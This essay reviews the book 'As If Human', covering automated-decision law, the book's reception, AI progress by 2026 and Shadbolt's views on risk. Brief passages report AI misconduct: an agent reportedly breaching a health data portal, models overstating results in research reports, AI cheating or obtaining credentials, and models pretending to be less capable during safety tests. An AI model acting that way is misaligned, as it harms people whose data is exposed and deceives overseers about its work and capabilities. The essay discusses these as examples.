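Defenders of the proverb can reply that the right to a human judge is a right to accountability, not to the most accurate decision. A defendant can question a human judge, appeal against her reasons, and tell her something the form had no place for. Voters or a disciplinary body can remove her. Tasioulas (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, gives this reply some philosophical support. He objects to AI ethics that aims only to satisfy as many human preferences as possible, and he thinks that procedures, and people's part in them, matter as well as outcomes. Sentencing suits his point better than bail does. A bail judge in New York had to predict one event, but a sentence also expresses what an offender deserves, and no later fact shows whether the judge got that right.

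This is a good reply, but accuracy still matters. Being able to ask a judge for her reasons is little comfort to a man who lost his job because she wrongly kept him in jail. Inconsistency is also a failure of accountability. Each of the 208 judges could presumably have given reasons for a sentence, but none could have justified the four years a colleague would have taken off it. Judges' stated reasons, like those of language models, can each sound fine and still leave out what made the difference. The remedy is also similar. Somebody has to compare many decisions, by humans as well as by machines, and make the court answer for the pattern.

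The words "if they so wish" help here, because a defendant who fears a harsh or prejudiced judge could choose the algorithm. But the choice has to be real. If the software takes five minutes and a human hearing is six months away, most people in a cell will choose the software.

### Automated decisions in law

European law has contained a version of this right since 2018. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision made solely by automated means if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still give their side, contest the decision and ask for a human to step in.

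The GDPR restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which could have let a company avoid the rule by having an employee click "approve". The EU's Court of Justice closed part of this gap in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that calculating a credit score can itself count as the automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. In February 2025, the court ruled in the case of an Austrian woman who was refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. She was entitled to an explanation she could understand of how the system had used her data. If the credit agency claimed a trade secret, a regulator or court had to weigh that claim against her rights. A similar rule might have helped Loomis in his dispute over COMPAS, although the GDPR does not cover criminal courts.

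Britain kept Article 22 after Brexit but has now replaced it through Section 80 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which came into force on 5 February 2026. Hogan Lovells' *AI and Automated Decision-Making in the UK (Part I)* describes this change, together with looser rules on reusing data for AI, as the most material divergence from the EU's GDPR since Brexit. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, calls the change a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". An employer who wants software to reject job applicants without human involvement no longer has to fit the decision into one of a few exceptions, but must tell applicants about such decisions and let them respond, contest the outcome and obtain human intervention.

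Lewis Silkin's *UK data reform becomes reality* (2026) notes that the stricter rules still apply to special category data, which includes information about health, ethnicity and religion. The details depend on guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office, the British regulator. Its consultation on a draft closed on 29 May 2026, according to Freeths' *ICO consults on updated automated decision making and profiling guidance*. Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM* calls the draft "relatively dense", partly because it has to cover both the relaxed and the strict rules.

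Neither law goes as far as the proverb. Article 22 comes closer, since it starts from a right to refuse automated decisions, but its exceptions cover many of the decisions that people would most like to refuse, such as those about credit. In Britain, software usually makes the decision first, and the person can ask for a human afterwards. The value of that depends on the reviewer. The applicant gets most of what Shadbolt and Hampson want if the reviewer has the authority to reverse the decision and can see that the software has mixed up two people of the same name, but not if the reviewer has ninety seconds per case and a target for agreeing with the computer.

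## How was the book received, and has its picture of AI held up?

Professional reviewers liked "As If Human" but mostly did not challenge its central argument. Thornhill reviewed it for the Financial Times in May 2024, the month it came out, together with Nigel Toon's "How AI Thinks" and Verity Harding's "AI Needs You". He called it "elegant and erudite" and summarised its main claim, its ideas about data and its proverbs without objecting to any of them. He found Toon, the co-founder of a British chip company, less convincing on regulation. He also conflated treating machines "as if humans were attached" with judging them morally as if they were humans.

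Reviewing the three books together was useful because Shadbolt and Hampson complain that companies launched powerful AI without consulting anyone, while Harding describes a case in which consultation worked. The philosopher Mary Warnock chaired a British committee on embryo research and in vitro fertilisation (IVF), which reported in 1984. Under the rules that followed, British parents have had some 400,000 IVF babies, and Harding argues that clear law attracted investment. But Warnock reported only six years after the birth of the first IVF baby, when few clinics offered the treatment. ChatGPT had millions of users within months, so a similar committee on chatbots would have had to start work before most politicians had heard of them.

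The unsigned review by Ethics Unwrapped probably dates from 2025 or later, since it gives 2025 as the book's year of publication. The reviewer calls Shadbolt and Hampson "AI Doubters" and lists the failures they collect, from a chess-playing robot that broke an opponent's hand to self-driving cars that killed people. The reviewer also mentions the growing gap between AI-rich and AI-poor countries, which other reviewers omit. The reviewer agrees with Shadbolt and Hampson on nearly everything and recommends the book, but does not ask who should be held responsible for a machine's decision when several companies contributed to it.

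Yale's publicity for Shadbolt and Hampson's paperback quotes two more reviews. Tom Knowles of The Telegraph enjoyed the "dry wit" and the debates about how a machine might embody fairness and whether it matters how we treat sex robots. The sex robot question reverses the as-if proposal, because it concerns what people do to machines. If the robot feels nothing, an objection to cruelty has to rest on what cruelty does to the owner or to other people. The economist Diane Coyle, who writes the blog The Enlightened Economist, found the book "well worth a read" and "very accessible". Publishers choose flattering lines, so these quotations are poor evidence of what Knowles and Coyle thought overall.

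Choice, a magazine that advises academic librarians on what to buy, gave the book its main honour by naming it an Outstanding Academic Title of 2024. According to Choice's *Outstanding Academic Titles*, the list includes about a tenth of the roughly 5,000 works the magazine reviews each year. The editors rely on the reviewer's evaluation, the reviewer's record and their own knowledge of the field. They look for good scholarship, originality, and value to undergraduates and the libraries that serve them. Choice (2024) announced 438 winners from 101 publishers that year. The listing is better evidence than the excerpts, because the editors had thousands of other books to choose from and no stake in this one. It shows that they thought students should have the book, though they may still have thought its argument wrong.

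### The endorsers and Oxford

Publishers usually collect endorsements before a book comes out, often from people the authors know. Three of this book's endorsers may well have meant what they wrote, but they were not disinterested, because they had ties to Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, which Shadbolt had helped to set up. Stephen Schwarzman's gift to the university paid for the institute, Louise Richardson was vice-chancellor when Oxford announced the gift, and Michael Ignatieff signed his endorsement as a member of the institute. The publicity gives Richardson's and Ignatieff's connections with Oxford but describes Schwarzman only as the head of Blackstone.

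Richardson thought that the book offered "grounds for optimism" in a field full of hand-wringing, while Ethics Unwrapped described Shadbolt and Hampson as "AI Doubters". Both descriptions fit, because the two men doubted that machines would soon think as people do but were hopeful that people could keep machines under control.

Stephen Slota, of the University of Texas at Austin's School of Information, wrote that the book's framework could address "future developments in AI alongside its current dynamics". By late 2026 there had been enough developments in AI to test that claim.

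### What ordinary readers disliked

The harshest comments come from readers on Goodreads, a book-rating website. Only 22 people had rated Shadbolt and Hampson's book there, giving it an average of 2.9 stars out of 5. One gave it five stars, and 16 gave it three or fewer. These ratings are weak evidence about readers in general because the group is small and self-selected. One reader called it an important book that raised issues they had not considered. But some of the complaints are more specific than anything in the published praise.

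One reader, writing in July 2024, found the prose hard to follow even on a second reading and disliked that Shadbolt and Hampson mention philosophical ideas and British public figures without explaining them. Coyle, Richardson, Ignatieff and Slota all called the book accessible, but all four have worked in universities and would have needed fewer explanations.

The same reader raised a more serious objection about privacy. By this account, Shadbolt and Hampson dismiss one argument about machines and privacy as a giant "as if" argument, although their whole book rests on one, and they don't explain why the reasoning fails in that case. The as-if proposal seems to apply. If it would be wrong for a clerk to read everyone's private letters, a program that scans everyone's messages should need just as good an excuse. Privacy may be different, though. A refused loan does the same damage whether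 a person or a program refuses it, but people object to a clerk reading their letters partly because another person then knows their secrets. Perhaps nobody knows them if only a program has processed them. A defender of the proposal could reply that the program still makes it easy for somebody to find out the secrets, or to act on what it found. Shadbolt and Hampson could reasonably have given either answer, but they needed to give one in a book that has this title and a chapter on privacy.

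In May 2025 another reader complained that the book repeated itself, had too much about Microsoft and could have been a paper. This reader dismissed its conclusions as "just a bunch of well wishes". At least one of the proverbs is more than that, since EU law now fines companies whose chatbots don't disclose that they are machines. A third reader, in January 2025, thought it absurd that Shadbolt and Hampson should ask halfway through whether AI raises new ethical challenges at all. But the question is reasonable, because if Bryson and Kime are right that AI is no different in kind from other products, much of AI ethics is existing ethics applied to AI.

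### Can machines match human thinking?

According to Ethics Unwrapped, Shadbolt and Hampson were unsure whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities, would ever arrive. They were certain, though, that AI would not match human thinking any time soon.

Many well-informed people had similar expectations in May 2024. Toon recalled a London taxi driver in 2021 who talked about "Ronaldo", "the governor" and "City" and expected his passenger to know that a club's former manager had lured a footballer back to the club, annoying its rivals. Thornhill repeated the story as an example of talk that an AI system would struggle, "at least for the moment", to understand, but current chatbots handle it easily.

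Better evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar, game-like puzzles without instructions. Players must work out the rules and the aim by experimenting, so the test measures something close to the versatility that Shadbolt and Hampson said machines lacked. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, humans could solve every puzzle and the leading AI models scored under 1%. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard set-up, as Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the same set-up and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models. The gap between Astra's two scores suggests that performance still depends a good deal on the software around the model, but even the lower score is far above what the leading models achieved in March.

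AI has gone further in mathematics, where it has contributed to work of a standard few people have ever reached. In October 2026 OpenAI released a computer-checked proof, found by AI, that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. The theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. The proof settles half of one of the Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize. A month later, mathematicians using AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, another of these problems.

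Two and a half years after publication, the confident half of the forecast has therefore failed, at least for puzzles and proofs. A defender could say that "human thinking" meant thinking the way people do, which a test score can't establish. On that reading, though, the forecast was about how machines work inside, and it gave readers little idea of what machines would soon be able to do.

Shadbolt and Hampson's doubt about AGI is harder to assess, because AI can do very well in mathematics and still fail elsewhere. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Epoch AI (2026) asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. With thousands of dollars to spend on experiments, the better model achieved 15% of the human method's gain and the other 2%, and both overstated their results in their reports. Newer models have since overtaken both. It is too early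 to say that AGI has arrived, but there is much less reason now than in 2024 to doubt that it ever will.

The Yang–Mills proof also shows how the as-if proposal applies to a kind of machine that Shadbolt and Hampson did not expect so soon. Five outside experts accepted the proof but said it did not properly credit the earlier human work it relied on. Mathematicians would make the same complaint about a colleague. OpenAI published the proof and can correct the record, so nobody needs to decide whether the AI knew it owed anyone credit.

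### Consciousness and a machine-made ethics

None of this progress settles whether machines are conscious. A model can solve every puzzle in a test, or describe pain using what it learned from people's writing, whether or not it feels anything. No one has refuted Shadbolt and Hampson's "not yet", but they were more confident than they should have been, given that they also ask on page 73, as quoted by Ethics Unwrapped, whether machines will ever be conscious "and, if so, how would we know". Without an answer to the second part, "not yet" is a reasonable guess, and so is "probably not, but we can't tell".

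Shadbolt and Hampson treat the prospect that AI will invent a new ethics as "symmetrical" to the question of machine consciousness. In 2026 the two look less alike. Whether a machine is conscious depends on what it is, while a moral theory is something it might produce, like a proof. AI has found mathematical arguments that people had missed, so it might also find moral ones.

There are two reasons for caution. Developers have no obvious way to train a model to be right about what we owe to animals or future generations, because a computer cannot check such claims as it can check a proof. Shadbolt and Hampson also set a very high bar by discussing an ethics "unrelated to any existing human ethics", which people might not recognise as ethics at all. A more ordinary possibility is that an AI does what human reformers have often done, and shows that people have been inconsistent in applying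 principles most of them accept. That could happen without any breakthrough. Under the as-if proposal, we would weigh the AI's argument as if a person had made it, which is sensible.

### Existential risk

Some AI researchers fear that very capable AI could escape human control and destroy humanity. All three books Thornhill reviewed "downplay, if not dismiss" this fear and treat it as speculative for now. He says their authors worry more about the power of a small group of executives on the American West Coast.

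Someone might rank the two dangers in that order because machines capable of such a catastrophe seem a long way off. That reason is much weaker than it was in 2024. They might also think that a few companies already have too much power over other people's lives. Progress in AI has not weakened that reason, since more capable systems make their owners more powerful. Someone with only the second reason should still worry about corporate power but can no longer assume that the other danger is distant.

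### Shadbolt in October 2026

Shadbolt's own emphasis has moved in this direction. *AI ethics should reflect common values of humanity, says UK AI expert* (Shao, 2026) reports an interview he gave to Xinhua, China's state news agency, at the World Summit AI in Zaandam, in the Netherlands. He was concerned that people may misuse AI for cyber-attacks, fraud or biological weapons. He also said that AI systems may pursue their goals in ways their developers did not expect, for example by cheating, hacking or obtaining credentials, and that advanced AI may eventually become hard for humans to control. As an example of unexpected behaviour, Shao mentions an OpenAI agent that reportedly breached a data portal linked to Australia's public healthcare system in June.

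He said existential risk from a hypothetical superintelligence was not his main focus, which fits Thornhill's account of the book. But he wanted researchers to keep studying recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop ever more capable versions of themselves. Google DeepMind's reports on its own work show why this still needs research. The lab said in October 2026 that its progress had not significantly sped up, although AI wrote most of its production code. In an interview published in late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains.

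Much of what Shadbolt said in the interview matches the book. He said that AI systems should "embody the best of us", which is close to the proverb about the best human values. He wanted governance to cover data, consent and the distribution of economic benefits as well as safety, and he wanted AI to serve more than national or commercial interests. Like the book, he drew on several moral traditions, and he said some of their principles have parallels in Confucian thought. An interviewer from a Chinese state agency may have encouraged that comparison, but it fits his view that societies share enough values to agree on some for AI. They probably do share many, such as honesty and fairness, but the dispute over COMPAS suggests that the harder task is agreeing on how to apply them. Both sides wanted a fair score but chose different measures of fairness.

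The larger change is in where Shadbolt thinks those values need to be. When he and Hampson wrote that human values protect us from machines (p. 143), they could have meant the values of the people who judge machines and make the rules. In the interview, Shadbolt said that safeguards and regulation may not be enough and that developers should also encode values in the systems themselves. The book had already discussed moral machines, and the report of the October 2024 Geneva talk on it mentions concern about aligning AI with human values, so this was not wholly new. But by 2026 he was asking how anyone could be confident that users would not talk a model into "cheating, lying or pretending to be less capable than it is".

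A model that pretends to be less capable than it is is an awkward case for the as-if proposal. Suppose a company tests whether its model can help someone make a biological weapon, and the model gives poor answers. If a human expert gave the same answers, we might not be able to tell from them alone whether she was ignorant or hiding what she knew. We would look for a motive or compare the answers with her other work. Testers can likewise compare the model's answers across many tasks or examine how the company trained it, but by then they are studying how the model works as well as judging what it produced.
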